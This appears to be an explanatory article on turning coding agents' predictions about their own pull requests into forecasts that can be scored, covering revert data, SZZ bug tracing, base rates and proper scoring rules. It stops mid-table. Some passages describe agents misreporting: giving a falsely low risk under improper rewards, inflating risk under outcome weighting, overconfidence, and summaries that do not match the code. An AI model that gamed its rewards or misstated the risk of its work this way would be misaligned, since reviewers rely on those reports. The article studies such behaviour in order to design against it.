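# Scoring AI agents' predictions about the consequences of their own changes

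## What is a predictive claim, and why can it not be checked when it is made?

A predictive claim is a statement by an AI agent about what will or will not happen after people accept its work. The agents discussed here are coding agents, which are language models that read a body of code, edit it, run programs and hand in a finished change with a written summary. The summary can contain both reports ("I ran the tests") and predictions ("this is safe to merge"). A reader can check a report against a log within seconds, but can't yet check a prediction because the events that would make it true or false haven't happened. The engineer must therefore accept or refuse the change without knowing whether the prediction is right. Training the agent to predict better is also difficult, because it depends on outcomes that may not be known for months.

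### The path of a change

Programmers keep a project's code in a repository, a shared store that preserves every earlier version. To change the code, a programmer makes a side copy (a branch), edits it and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the edits into the main version. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, the page for each pull request shows a diff (the lines added and removed), the reviewers' discussion and the results of automated checks. Many of these checks are tests, small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the output with the expected output. When the reviewers approve and the checks pass, someone merges the change.

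Coding agents can now do most of this themselves. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) describes agents that start from a plain-language description of a feature, write the code and its tests, fix the bugs they find and prepare the pull request. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) covers 33,596 pull requests that five such agents made to public projects, which merged 71.48% of them. Merging can also be automatic. GitHub's *Incorporating changes from a pull request* describes a setting that merges a change once it meets the project's requirements.

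Deployment is the step that brings merged code to users, and careful teams do it in stages. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes the usual method, in which a small part of the service (the "canary") runs the new version while the rest runs the old one, and engineers compare the two. If a faulty version fails 20% of the requests it handles but handles only 5% of the traffic, the overall error rate is 1%, and the team can roll the version back before most users notice. Teams take this care because, in Google's experience, new code and new configuration trigger most incidents.

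A change can still go wrong after all this. Someone may revert it (undo it with a later change), or it may cause a production incident, a recorded failure that affects the running service. Neither is rare enough to ignore. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days and found a revert rate of 11.5% for human authors and rates from 6.1% (OpenAI Codex) to 14.5% (Devin) for the five agents. These figures are approximate because Kraishan identified reverts by the wording of later commit messages on the most-changed file, which misses silent rewrites and could count reverts of other changes to the same file. Still, they show that a merge does not settle whether a change was good. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) analysed 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents and similarly concluded that getting merged does not reliably reflect the quality of the code afterwards.

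### A running example

Suppose an agent works on a payment service that sends each payment to a bank over the network. Some of these network calls fail. Retry logic is the code that decides whether to try a failed call again, how many times, and how long to wait before each retry. The agent raises the limit from one retry to three so that fewer customers see an error. In the pull request, it gives a 5% chance that someone will revert the change, or name it as a cause of a production incident, within 90 days of merging.

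| Date | Day | Event | State of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March 2026 | before merging | The agent edits the code, runs the tests, opens the pull request and states its 5% | Forecast made |
| 3 March | 0 | The checks pass and an engineer merges the change | The 90-day window opens |
| 4 March | 1 | The new version handles 5% of payments | Open |
| 6 March | 3 | The new version handles all payments | Open |
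| 17 March | 14 | Another team changes a timeout setting | Open |
| 30 April | 58 | Traffic peaks at the end of the month | Open |
| 1 June | 90 | The window closes | Settled as "no failure", if none has occurred |

The agent reports a probability of failure, p (here 0.05), but nobody observes the true probability, q. The outcome, y, is 1 if the failure happens and 0 if it does not. A revert or an incident can settle the claim as y = 1 on any day in the window, but it can be settled as y = 0 only on the last day.

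### Reports and predictions

Consider three sentences that the agent might put in its summary.

The claim "I ran the tests" is about the past, so a reviewer can check it against the log of commands the agent executed in its session. Agents do sometimes make false reports. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) deals with descriptions that do not match the code change they accompany. But a reviewer who suspects a mismatch can compare the description with the diff on the same page.

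"The tests pass" is a claim about the code as it now stands, so anyone with a copy can check it by running the tests again, several times if some give unstable results. Often they don't need to, because the hosting site stores the results. Ehsani and colleagues, for example, looked up the recorded checks on the last commit of each pull request to see what had failed.

When an agent predicts "this will not break the deployment", there is no log to check and nothing to rerun. The failure can come weeks later, as it did in Google's outage of 12 June 2025. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a customer's status page, reproduces Google's incident report. On 29 May, Google's engineers added a feature to the system that checks whether incoming requests are within policy and quota. They rolled it out region by region without problems, because the faulty code would run only after a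 certain kind of policy change. That change came two weeks later. It contained blank fields and spread worldwide within seconds, and the program crashed in every region. If an agent had made the prediction on 29 May, the completed rollout would have seemed to confirm it.

Retry logic is prone to the same trouble, and a little arithmetic explains why. Mehan and Saluja (2026), in *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems*, consider a service that fails each request with probability f while its callers retry up to n times. For every original request the service then receives, on average,

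1 + f + f² + … + fⁿ

requests. On a good day, with f at 1%, this comes to about 1.01 whether the limit is one retry or three. The agent's change is practically invisible. If the bank's system starts failing half of its requests, the old limit gives 1.5 and the new one 1.875, and the extra load arrives when the bank can least absorb it. Where three layers of services each retry three times, the factors multiply, to as much as 6.6.

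The formula overstates the load in practice. When Mehan and Saluja simulated a chain of five services, full queues turned requests away, and the largest increase in load they measured was 1.34-fold. Retries still did harm when three of the five services were failing 60% of requests. A standard policy of three retries cut the share of successful requests from 55.4% with no retries to 41.5%.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) collects public reports of similar outages, in which an overload persisted after its trigger had gone. Retries sustained more than half of them. Load spikes were among the triggers in about 35% of the cases, and about 45% had more than one trigger. Huang and colleagues stress that the root cause of such a failure is the way the parts of a system behave together under load, not a specific bug. A reviewer could read every line of the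 agent's diff, find nothing wrong, and still not know what the bank's system, the timeout setting and the traffic will be like on 30 April.

### What present evidence can do

The evidence available on 2 March still changes the probability of failure, sometimes by a lot. Kraishan's 11.5% is a rough starting point for changes of this kind, although it covers only reverts. Suppose the agent runs a load test that exposes 60% of the changes that will fail (an invented figure) and never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 such changes, 115 will fail. The test exposes 69 of them and passes the other 46, along with the 885 sound changes. A change that passes therefore has a 46 in 931 chance of failing, or just under 5%. A better test would lower that chance, but it would reach zero only if the test exposed every failure, including those that depend on settings nobody has chosen yet.

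Evidence can also raise the probability. According to the report that Ventrata reproduced, the faulty code of 29 May lacked proper error handling and had no switch for enabling it gradually. A careful reader of the code could have seen both flaws that day and put the risk well above the usual rate, but could not have known whether or when the policy change that triggered the failure would come.

A probability is the right way to state what one does not know, even if software is deterministic and a change either contains a flaw or does not. A 5% chance of failure partly expresses ignorance about the code, but removing that ignorance would not be enough to settle the prediction. Even a mathematical proof that the retry logic meets its specification would leave open whether the specification suits next month's traffic.

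### Why training must treat the claim as a forecast

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and reward. The policy is the model, viewed as a rule for choosing the next action. A rollout is one recorded attempt at a task, from the instructions to the final answer. The reward is the rollout's numerical score, and the update adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which the policy generates a batch of rollouts, a checker scores them, an update changes the policy, and the new policy generates the next batch. In one common variant, the model attempts each task several times, and the update favours the attempts that scored above the average for that task.

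Under the standard reward for coding agents, as *CodeLift* (2026) describes it, a rollout earns a reward if the final code passes every hidden test, and none otherwise. This works because the tests can be run as soon as the rollout ends, and the same code should get the same result if it is tested again later.

A single outcome is weak evidence of how good the judgement behind a prediction was, so it would be a mistake to wait until day 90 and reward "this is safe" if it came true. Suppose one change has a 1% chance of failing and another has a 40% chance. "Safe" is more likely to be right than "not safe" for both, so a right-or-wrong reward would train the agent to write the same sentence for both, and the engineer would not learn that one is much riskier. An agent that had not looked at the riskier change at all would still be rewarded 60% of the time for calling it safe.

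It is just as easy to mistake an accurate forecast for a bad one. If an agent correctly gives each of 200 changes a 5% chance of failing, about ten will fail. Judged one at a time, the forecasts for those ten look like mistakes, but they were as accurate as the other 190. Only the results of many changes can show that the forecasts were wrong. If 40 of the 200 failed, for example, 5% was far too low. The agent therefore has to state a probability, and its reward has to depend on how well its probabilities match outcomes over many changes. People must also agree beforehand on what counts as "breaking" the deployment and whose record they will use to decide whether it happened.

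### Two kinds of delay

Researchers use "delayed reward" for two quite different difficulties, and an agent that forecasts the fate of its own changes runs into both.

One is a delay in steps, which *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measures as the number of steps between an influential action and its outcome. Coding agents take many steps. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) puts typical agent rollouts at 10 to more than 100 turns, where each turn is a model response followed by a result from the environment. It cites one setup that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). If the only reward comes at the end, a wrong decision at turn 3 receives the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it. In the running example, the agent might choose the retry limit at turn 3 and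 then spend sixty turns on tests and documentation, which makes it hard to find the turn that mattered.

The other delay is in calendar time, between the end of the rollout and the outcome. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the example of recommender systems, where the true reward may take weeks to determine. This delay doesn't depend on the length of the rollout. "No failure" can't be confirmed until 1 June even for a one-line change that took the agent three turns, while a hundred-turn rollout that ends in hidden tests can be rewarded within minutes. Other people can also affect the outcome during this delay. The agent makes most of the decisions between turn 3 and the end of the rollout, but between 3 March and 1 June engineers set timeouts, merge other changes and decide what to revert.

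The model can also change before its prediction is checked. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor trains its coding model on the reactions of real users. Feedback on a suggested edit arrives within an hour, and the company can release a new version of the model as often as every five hours. That speed keeps the training data almost entirely on-policy, meaning that the version being trained is also the version that produced the data. At that pace, the company could release 432 new versions in 90 days, and the result of the retry change would reach a different version from the one that made the prediction.

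*Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies with Applications to Recommender Systems* (2018) argues that the number of days a forecaster waits matters less than the number of predictions it makes before any feedback arrives. An agent that opens one pull request a week has made about a dozen forecasts by the time its first window closes, while one that opens a hundred a day has made 9,000. If the second agent misjudges retry logic, it may have repeated the mistake in many of them.

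## How does "safe to merge" become a forecast that can be scored?

Suppose an agent raises the payment service's retry limit from one to three, and on day 40 an engineer lowers it to two. One colleague may call the agent's change safe because nothing broke and customers still get an extra retry, while another may disagree because someone had to undo half of it. They agree on all the facts, but "safe to merge" doesn't specify which events would make it false, so waiting longer won't settle the argument. Scoring the agent requires a more exact prediction, written before the merge.

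### The parts of a scorable claim

For the retry change, that sentence could be: "If engineers merge this change as it stands, there is a 5% chance that within 90 days either someone will undo all or part of it or the written review of a production incident will name it as a cause."

The event is the failure, defined so that two people working independently from the same records would agree on whether it happened. Under the wording "in whole or in part", the disputed change on day 40 counts as a failure, so y = 1. A team could just as reasonably count only a full return to one retry, but it should choose before merging, when nobody has a stake in the answer.

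The window sets the date when the claim can be scored as correct if no failure has occurred. Without a window, a failure could still prove the agent wrong at any time, so the claim could never be confirmed. A longer window catches more late failures but delays the score.

The condition, "if engineers merge this change as it stands", ties the forecast to one version of the code. This matters because reviewers and developers often edit an agent's code before it is merged. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 567 pull requests that developers made with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, but 45.1% of the merged ones were edited further first, and nearly half of those had edits that included bug fixes. If a reviewer repairs the retry code before merging it, 90 days without a problem are no evidence about the version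 the agent gave 5%. The old forecast should lapse, and the agent should make a new one for the final version. The forecast also lapses if nobody merges the change.

The source is the record that settles the claim, here the commit history and the company's incident reviews. Because records can disappear, a team needs a rule for missing ones. When Kraishan requested the later history of 30,721 pull requests, 991 were unavailable because they or their repositories had been deleted or legally blocked. Voiding the claim in such cases is safer than counting a missing record as a success.

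Many things change in 90 days, so the forecast needs a rule for deciding whether the merged change caused a failure. In the example, the incident review has to name the retry change. This rule is crude when several changes contribute to one failure, but people can apply it without reopening the investigation.

The last part of the forecast is the probability, p. The table shows four common sentences converted in this way. Every row has the same condition, and the thresholds and probabilities are only illustrations.

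| Agent's sentence | Event that makes y = 1 | Window | Source | Rule for cause | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe to merge" | Someone undoes the change in whole or in part, or it contributes to a production incident | 90 days from merging | Commit history, incident reviews | The later commit restores some of the old behaviour, or the review names the change | 5% |
| "Will not break the deployment" | Engineers halt the rollout or roll it back | Until the new version has handled all payments for 24 hours | Deployment log | The old version, running alongside, does not show the same fault | 2% |
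| "Backwards compatible" | A program that already uses the service needs a change to keep working | 30 days from merging | Bug tracker | The program works again with the old version | 1% |
| "No performance impact" | The time within which 99% of payments finish rises by more than 10% | 30 days from merging | Weekly replay of newly recorded payments | Both versions process the same payments on the same machine, in random order | 4% |

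These claims can come apart. The Google code of 29 May 2025 would have passed the deployment test and failed the 90-day one.

The performance claim needs a threshold because almost any edit changes running time a little, and measurements are noisy. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment where linking a program's parts in a different order turned an apparent speed-up into a slowdown. In another, on cloud machines, researchers could detect a 10% slowdown only when both versions ran on the same machine in random order. The claim must also cover payments that customers have not yet made to count as a forecast. If the agent means a fixed set of old payments, the claim is only a report, because a reviewer can run the comparison today.

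Reviewers are already suspicious of claims that a change is safe to merge. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers said they would be less willing to accept a change that had passed its automated checks, with no further explanation, if an AI had written it. The gap between AI-written and human-written changes was widest where correctness depended on preserving existing behaviour, on performance or on hidden side effects.

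### Which record should count as failure?

The merge decision is the quickest outcome to score a forecast against, often arriving within hours, but reviewers sometimes merge bad changes and reject sound ones. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 353 rejected pull requests by agents and found a visible failure by the agent in only 35.7%. Another 31.2% were rejected because of the project's workflow, and 33.1% left no evidence of a reason. Treating every rejection as a sign of bad code would therefore mislabel many sound changes.

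Scoring agents on merge decisions would also reward faulty work. Qi and colleagues re-ran 30 merged changes in which agents had tried to make software faster. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, three delivered less than claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behaviour on inputs that the tests did not cover. Across the whole study, an agent's track record in a repository predicted acceptance better than most properties of the code, so an agent that learned from merge decisions would partly learn which agents maintainers trust.

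Qi and colleagues also cite *Beyond Bug Fixes*, which found that merging is an unreliable sign of quality. The study used SonarQube, a program that searches code for suspicious patterns without running it, to check the code before and after each of 1,210 bug fixes. SonarQube flagged at least one new issue in 190 of the fixes (about 16%). Most issues concerned maintainability, such as duplicated text or needless complexity. Only 48 were classed as bugs, but 23 of those were calls with the wrong number of arguments, an error that can crash a Python program when it reaches the line. The study had no human comparison group. It is good evidence that flaws get past reviewers, but it did not observe the software in use, so it cannot show how often those flaws hurt anyone.

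A revert is a stronger sign of regret, since someone chose to remove the change. But engineers often repair a faulty change instead, and a count of reverts misses those repairs. It also includes some working changes that the team dropped because its plans changed. On balance, it probably undercounts failures.

Later bug fixes capture many of the repairs that reverts miss, and the choice between the two labels can change the conclusion about agents. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked individual lines of code in 182 repositories until a later commit changed or deleted them, then classified the purpose of that commit. Bug fixes changed or deleted lines written by agents at a rate 51% higher than lines written by people. For reverts the estimate was 42% higher, but the uncertainty ranged from 43% lower to more than three times as high, so the revert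 data alone could not show whether agents did worse. The bug-fix label can wrongly count code as faulty, because a fix may alter lines that were never wrong.

A production incident is the outcome closest to what the engineer fears. It is also the hardest to study from outside, since companies rarely publish their incident records, and none of these studies of public repositories uses them. Incident records miss slow damage that nobody notices and faults too small for a formal review. They also depend on investigators identifying the right change. The forecast in the running example covers both reverts and incidents, but it still misses some faults. If an engineer patches the retry code on day 20 and no incident occurs, the record will show y = 0.

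### Tracing a bug fix back to its cause

To close that gap, a team has to connect each bug fix with the change that made it necessary. The standard method comes from Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller (2005), in *When Do Changes Induce Fixes?*, and is called SZZ after their initials. It has four steps:

1. Find a commit that fixes a bug, by searching commit messages for bug numbers and words like "fixed" and checking the matches against the bug database.
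2. List the lines that the fix changed or deleted.
3. Look up which earlier commit last touched each of those lines. In Git, the most common system for storing code history, the command for this is `git blame`.
4. Discard commits made after someone reported the bug, unless other evidence counts against them.

In the paper's example, a user reported a bug on 3 April 2003, and the fix altered three lines. Programmers had last edited those lines on 12 February, 23 May and 10 June. Only the February edit came before the report, and it contained a division by zero.

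SZZ relies on fixes editing the faulty lines. Suppose the agent's retries overload the bank. If an engineer fixes this by lowering the retry limit, SZZ correctly identifies the agent's commit. If the engineer adds code that pauses retries during an outage and deletes nothing, SZZ has no old line to trace. If the engineer instead changes the timeout setting in another file, SZZ traces the bug to the commit that last edited the timeout.

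These cases are common. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (Lyu, Kang and colleagues, 2023) tested six versions of the method on 76,046 pairs of bug-fixing and bug-causing commits that Linux developers had labelled. About 17% of the fixes had no line to trace, and more than 13% of the bug-causing commits shared no file with their fix. Precision (the share of flagged commits that had caused a bug) and recall (the share of bug-causing commits that the method found) were both between 0.40 and 0.60.

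SZZ can go wrong even earlier, when identifying bug fixes. People file requests for improvements as "bugs", and SZZ then traces every commit that answers one back to a supposed cause. *Problems with SZZ and Features* (2019) found that in a typical project SZZ identified 92.4% of the true causes but added nearly as many false ones. Removing the mislabelled fixes from the data reduced false causes to about 12%. Cleaning up the bug tracker may therefore improve the labels more than a better tracing algorithm would.

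Some bugs are not introduced by any commit because their cause lies outside the project's own history, as when the bank changes how its system responds to repeated requests. *ApacheJIT* (2022), a dataset for predicting defects, lists these "extrinsic" bugs among the things SZZ cannot identify.

Language models have improved the tracing considerably. *AgentSZZ* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent five tools for searching code history and let it follow leads across files. On 1,500 Linux fixes, it reached a precision of 0.788 and a recall of 0.711, compared with 0.452 and 0.578 for the original method. On some Apache projects, recall was only 0.452, partly because the agent tended to name one cause when there were several.

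If 50 of 1,000 changes introduce a bug and the Linux figures carry over, the original SZZ would flag about 64 changes, 29 correctly and 35 wrongly. The recorded failure rate of 6.4% would be close to the true 5%, but more than half of the flags would be wrong and 21 faulty changes would be missed. The newer method would flag about 45 changes, 36 of them correctly. With either method, scoring rewards the agent for predicting which changes will be flagged. Under the original SZZ, the agent can therefore learn to predict bugs when it changes lines that other people often edit, whether or not its code is wrong.

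AgentSZZ also has an explicit rule for deciding what caused a bug. A commit that merely exposes or triggers an existing bug does not count as the cause, and in doubtful cases the agent checks whether the bug would exist without the commit. Under this rule, the cause of Google's outage was the code of 29 May, not the policy change that triggered it. The rule is harder to apply to the retry limit. If three retries bring down a bank's system that was already close to overload, engineers will disagree about whether the limit was faulty or exposed a weakness in that system. A team that adopts the rule should decide in advance how to classify such cases.

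### Judging a forecast against the base rate

Even after the event is defined, a 5% forecast is hard to interpret unless we know how often comparable changes fail. Kraishan's study has the most direct figures for agents. It covers 37,623 pull requests opened between December 2024 and July 2025 in public repositories with more than 100 stars. Five commercial agents wrote 33,596 of them, and people wrote the other 4,027 in repositories where agents also worked.

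The 90-day revert rate, counted from commit messages, was 6.1% for Codex, 14.5% for Devin and 11.5% for people. The other three agents had rates between 10.5% and 12.5%, too close to the human rate to distinguish from it.

If every agent wrote "safe to merge" on every change, the statement would be right by this measure 93.9% of the time for Codex and 85.5% for Devin. Codex would look like the better forecaster even though neither agent had examined any code. The same problem affects probabilities. A 10% risk forecast is well above the usual rate for a Codex change but somewhat below it for a Devin change. An agent shows forecasting skill only if its probabilities do better than repeating the base rate for every change.

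Kraishan used existing pull requests, so could not assign tasks to agents at random. Because users may give Devin harder work, the gap between 6.1% and 14.5% does not measure how much riskier the retry change would become if Devin wrote it. This matters less for forecasting, because a forecaster can use a base rate without knowing why changes fail, as long as next month's tasks resemble last year's.

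The forecast needs a suitable comparison group, because revert rates differ widely between projects. In *Why are Commits Being Reverted?*, Shimagaki, Kamei and colleagues (2016) found that developers in six industrial and open-source projects reverted between 1% and 5% of commits, well below Kraishan's human rate, though they counted single commits rather than whole pull requests. The ideal group for the running example would be earlier changes to retry logic in the same payment service, but there may be only a dozen of them. Even Kraishan's figure for Claude Code, which rests on 267 merged pull requests, is compatible with odds of a revert from 40% below the human level to 36% above it. A sensible forecaster starts with the rate for a large group and adjusts it as specific evidence comes in. The agent's 5% forecast covers incidents as well as reverts, yet it is less than half the human rate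 for reverts alone, so it needs support from evidence like the load test described earlier.

### Numbers or words?

Agents rarely attach a probability to a pull request today. Watanabe and colleagues propose adding a "confidence card" to each one that lists the plan the agent followed, its key assumptions, the alternatives it considered and the edge cases it knows about. They noticed that pull requests rejected for poor design often included no reasons for the design. The card contains no probability or time window, so nobody could score it as a forecast.

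A post on the blog tianpan.co (2026) argues that even a well-calibrated probability is the wrong thing to show, because readers can't act on a badge of 0.87 but can act on a sentence that names what the model did not check. In the case it describes, users accepted wrong answers marked 0.92 as readily as wrong answers marked 0.61. This is one practitioner's opinion, but it fits the results of a survey of 239 practitioners. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) found that reviewers feel they must defend an approval more explicitly when an AI wrote the code, and a bare number gives them little to defend it with.

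Words with defined meanings are a possible compromise. In *PROBE* (2026), a study of the bugs that coding agents find, an agent may mark a verdict "High" only if it tried to prove itself wrong and failed, or if the code leaves no other possibility. If the verdict relies on a caller whose code the agent has not read, the agent can mark it no higher than "Low". GitHub now shows a confidence level and a rationale when an agent sorts bug reports and requests, but not when it opens pull requests.

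Such levels describe what the agent did, and a team could score them by counting how often "High" turns out wrong. But a scale with two or three steps is too coarse. Changes with a 1% and a 4% risk would probably get the same word, though a team that merges a thousand of each would see about ten failures from one group and forty from the other. Vague words also make overconfidence hard to detect. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that one model expected 73% of its finished solutions to succeed when 35% did. This gap could be measured because the model gave numbers instead of writing "fairly confident" each time.

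In the pull request for the retry change, the agent could give its 5% forecast with the event and the time window. It could then add that it assumes the bank will keep failing about 1% of requests, that it considered longer pauses between retries, and that it has not tested what happens when the bank fails half of the requests. A reviewer can run that missing test before merging, although the forecast itself can't be scored until 1 June.

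## Which scoring rules reward an honest probability?

When the window for the retry change closes on 1 June, a training system can compute a reward from the agent's 5% prediction and the recorded outcome. Statisticians call the formula a scoring rule. Training with some plausible formulas teaches an agent to report a probability other than the one it believes.

### Why a right-or-wrong reward fails

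According to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), a standard reward for training reasoning models is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an agent must label each change "safe" or "not safe", and 95% of changes are safe, always answering "safe" earns an average reward of 0.95, while flagging a random 5% of changes earns 0.905. Knowing which changes are riskier doesn't help much, because a warning increases the expected reward only when failure is more likely than not, which is rare.

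Asking an agent for a probability does not ensure an honest answer, because some scoring rules give a higher expected reward for a dishonest one. A natural reward would be 1 − |p − y|, where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true risk is 5%, the expected reward is 0.95 − 0.9p, which is highest at p = 0. An agent that believes the risk is 5% can therefore raise its expected reward from 0.905 to 0.95 by reporting zero.

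### Proper and strictly proper rules

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if no other report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. They trace the idea to a 1952 paper by Good and the name to Winkler and Murphy in 1968.

Training needs a strictly proper rule, because a rule that is proper but not strictly proper may not give the agent a reason to report its exact probability. Suppose a team asks for a probability but only checks whether it falls on the correct side of 50%. This rule is proper, since an agent that believes 5% can't do better than report 5%. But the agent would do equally well reporting 1% or 49%.

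Infinitely many scoring rules reward an honest probability, as a graph of expected scores shows. For a fixed report p, the expected score is a weighted average of the score after a failure and the score after a success, so plotting it against the true risk q gives a straight line. Plotting the expected score of the honest report at each q gives a curve. Gneiting and Raftery prove that, apart from some technical conditions, a rule is strictly proper exactly when this curve bends upwards everywhere and each report's line touches it only at q = p. The expected score of a dishonest report therefore lies below the curve, and the vertical gap is the expected score the agent loses by misreporting.

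A proper scoring rule guarantees only that an honest probability maximizes the agent's expected score. The agent may still gain by misreporting if its forecast also affects a task reward it earns, or determines whether anyone merges the change.

### The Brier and log scores

For event probabilities, forecasters most often use the Brier score or the log score, as Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*. The Brier score is (p − y)², and lower is better. With probability q the change fails and the agent's loss is (1 − p)², and otherwise the loss is p². The expected loss is therefore

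q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The agent controls only (p − q)², which is zero when it reports q. The remainder, q(1 − q), is the loss that even a perfectly informed forecaster would expect, because the outcome is uncertain.

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and higher is better. Its expected value is

q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p).

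The slope of this expression with respect to p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = q. Reversing the sign turns the score into a loss, which also splits into two parts. The unavoidable part is the entropy, −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q). The cost of misreporting is

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Both the Brier score and the log score give the best expected result for reporting the true risk, but they penalize errors differently. If the true risk is 5%, reporting either 1% or 9% raises the expected Brier penalty by 0.0016. The expected log penalty rises by 0.041 for reporting 1% and by 0.011 for reporting 9%, so the log score penalizes an agent much more for understating a small risk than for overstating it by the same amount.

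### Telling a 5% risk from a 1% risk

Suppose the retry change and many others like it each have a true risk of 5%, and a second agent gives each a probability of 1%. How many claims must resolve before the scores show that the second agent is worse?

The second agent's Brier score is better by 0.0024 when a change is sound (0.0001 against 0.0025) and worse by 0.0776 when a change fails (0.9801 against 0.9025). On average, its score is worse by 0.05 × 0.0776 − 0.95 × 0.0024 = 0.0016 per claim. The difference between the agents' scores shifts by 0.08 depending on the outcome, so its standard deviation is 0.08 × √(0.05 × 0.95), or 0.0174. Over n claims, the standard error of the average difference is 0.0174/√n. The average difference equals two standard errors when n is 475. The same calculation for the log score gives about 300 claims.

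| | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable expected loss at q = 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.1985 |
| Extra expected loss from reporting 0.01 | 0.0016 | 0.0413 |
| Standard deviation of the difference on one claim | 0.0174 | 0.360 |
| Claims needed for two standard errors | 475 | 304 |
| Failures expected among them | 24 | 15 |

The log score needs fewer claims because its break-even point is further from the true failure rate. When each agent repeats a single number, the comparison depends only on the share of changes that fail. The 5% agent gets the better Brier score if more than 3% of changes fail, and the better log score if more than 2.5% do. With a true rate of 5%, chance is less likely to push the observed share below 2.5% than below 3%.

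This calculation has the form of the Diebold–Mariano test, which divides the average score difference by its standard error. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes versions of the test for forecasts with overlapping horizons, whose errors tend to be correlated. Errors on claims with overlapping 90-day windows tend to be correlated too. If one bank outage leads engineers to revert ten retry changes, those ten failures carry less information than ten independent ones, and the team will need more than 475 claims. Even if the claims are independent and the expected difference is two standard errors, the measured difference will be that large only about half the time.

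At one change a week, collecting 475 claims takes nine years. An auditor who only wants to know whether the 1% forecasts are too low can find out sooner by counting failures. Four or more failures in 100 changes would occur less than 2% of the time if each change had a 1% risk, but 74% of the time if the risk were 5%. Lerch and colleagues point out that the most powerful test between two fully specified forecasts adds up their log-score differences, but uses a cut-off calculated in advance from the forecasts. The Diebold–Mariano test estimates its cut-off from the data, which makes it much less powerful when failures are rare.

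### Rare failures that cost a lot

The gap of 0.0016 is small in Brier points, but it can be expensive for the team. Suppose an incident costs 50 times as much as a further check that would prevent it, so the check is worth making whenever the risk exceeds 2%. If the risk is actually 5%, a team that trusts the 1% forecast skips the check and loses, on average, 50 × 0.05 − 1 = 1.5 times the cost of the check per change. A reward that hardly distinguishes the two forecasts gives the agent little reason to learn the difference.

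The obvious remedy is to multiply the score by, say, 20 whenever a change fails. This makes the rule improper. Lerch and colleagues cite a proof that multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome shifts the best report by that same weight. For a 5% risk, the best report becomes

(20 × 0.05) / (20 × 0.05 + 0.95) = 0.51.

The agent would learn to report about a 50% chance of failure for an ordinary change. If a company looks at forecasts only in incident reviews, it scores only the changes that failed. This is even worse, because the agent then gets its best score by always reporting a 100% chance of failure.

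In a simulation by Lerch and colleagues, a deliberately biased forecaster always predicted values that were far too high. Its average log loss over all cases was 5.90, compared with 1.22 for an ideal forecaster. On the highest 5% of outcomes, however, the biased forecaster had the lower loss, 1.88 compared with 2.30.

A team can safely use weights that it fixes before the outcome. It could count every claim about the payment service 20 times as much as a claim about the documentation, regardless of what happens to either. It could also choose a proper rule that is sensitive to small probabilities. Such a rule can be understood in terms of many imaginary teams, each of which holds a change back when the forecast exceeds its own cutoff c. Each imaginary team loses 1 − c when it merges a change that fails and c when it holds back a sound one. Averaging these losses over all cutoffs gives a proper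 score, and the weights on the cutoffs determine which one.

Weighting all cutoffs equally gives the Brier score, up to a constant factor. Weighting each cutoff c by 1/(c(1 − c)) gives the log score, which therefore counts a cutoff of 3% almost nine times as heavily as one of 50%. A rule that puts nearly all its weight on cutoffs near 50% can be strictly proper and still barely reward an agent for distinguishing 1% from 5%.

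Under the log score, an agent that reports zero probability of a failure that then happens gets minus infinity. No training system can use that score, so engineers put a floor under it. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats any probability below 0.001 for the actual outcome as 0.001, and shows that the rule is then no longer proper. If the true risk of failure is 1 in 2,000, for example, the agent gets the best expected score by reporting zero.

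### Calibration and discrimination

The average Brier score combines two skills. Ye and colleagues separate them with a formula that Murphy published in 1973:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

The terms are calculated from groups of changes that the agent gave the same probability. Reliability is the average squared gap between each group's forecast and its actual failure rate. It measures calibration error, so it should be low. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's failure rate and the overall failure rate. It measures discrimination and should be high. Uncertainty is the overall failure rate times one minus that rate, which no forecaster can change.

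In this example, 50 of 1,000 changes fail. An informed agent can pick out 100 riskier changes, of which 23 fail, leaving 27 failures among the other 900. The uncertainty is 0.0475 for every agent. The last column of the table gives the AUC, the chance that an agent assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen change that fails than to a randomly chosen one that doesn't, with ties counted as half.

| Forecasts | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | AUC |
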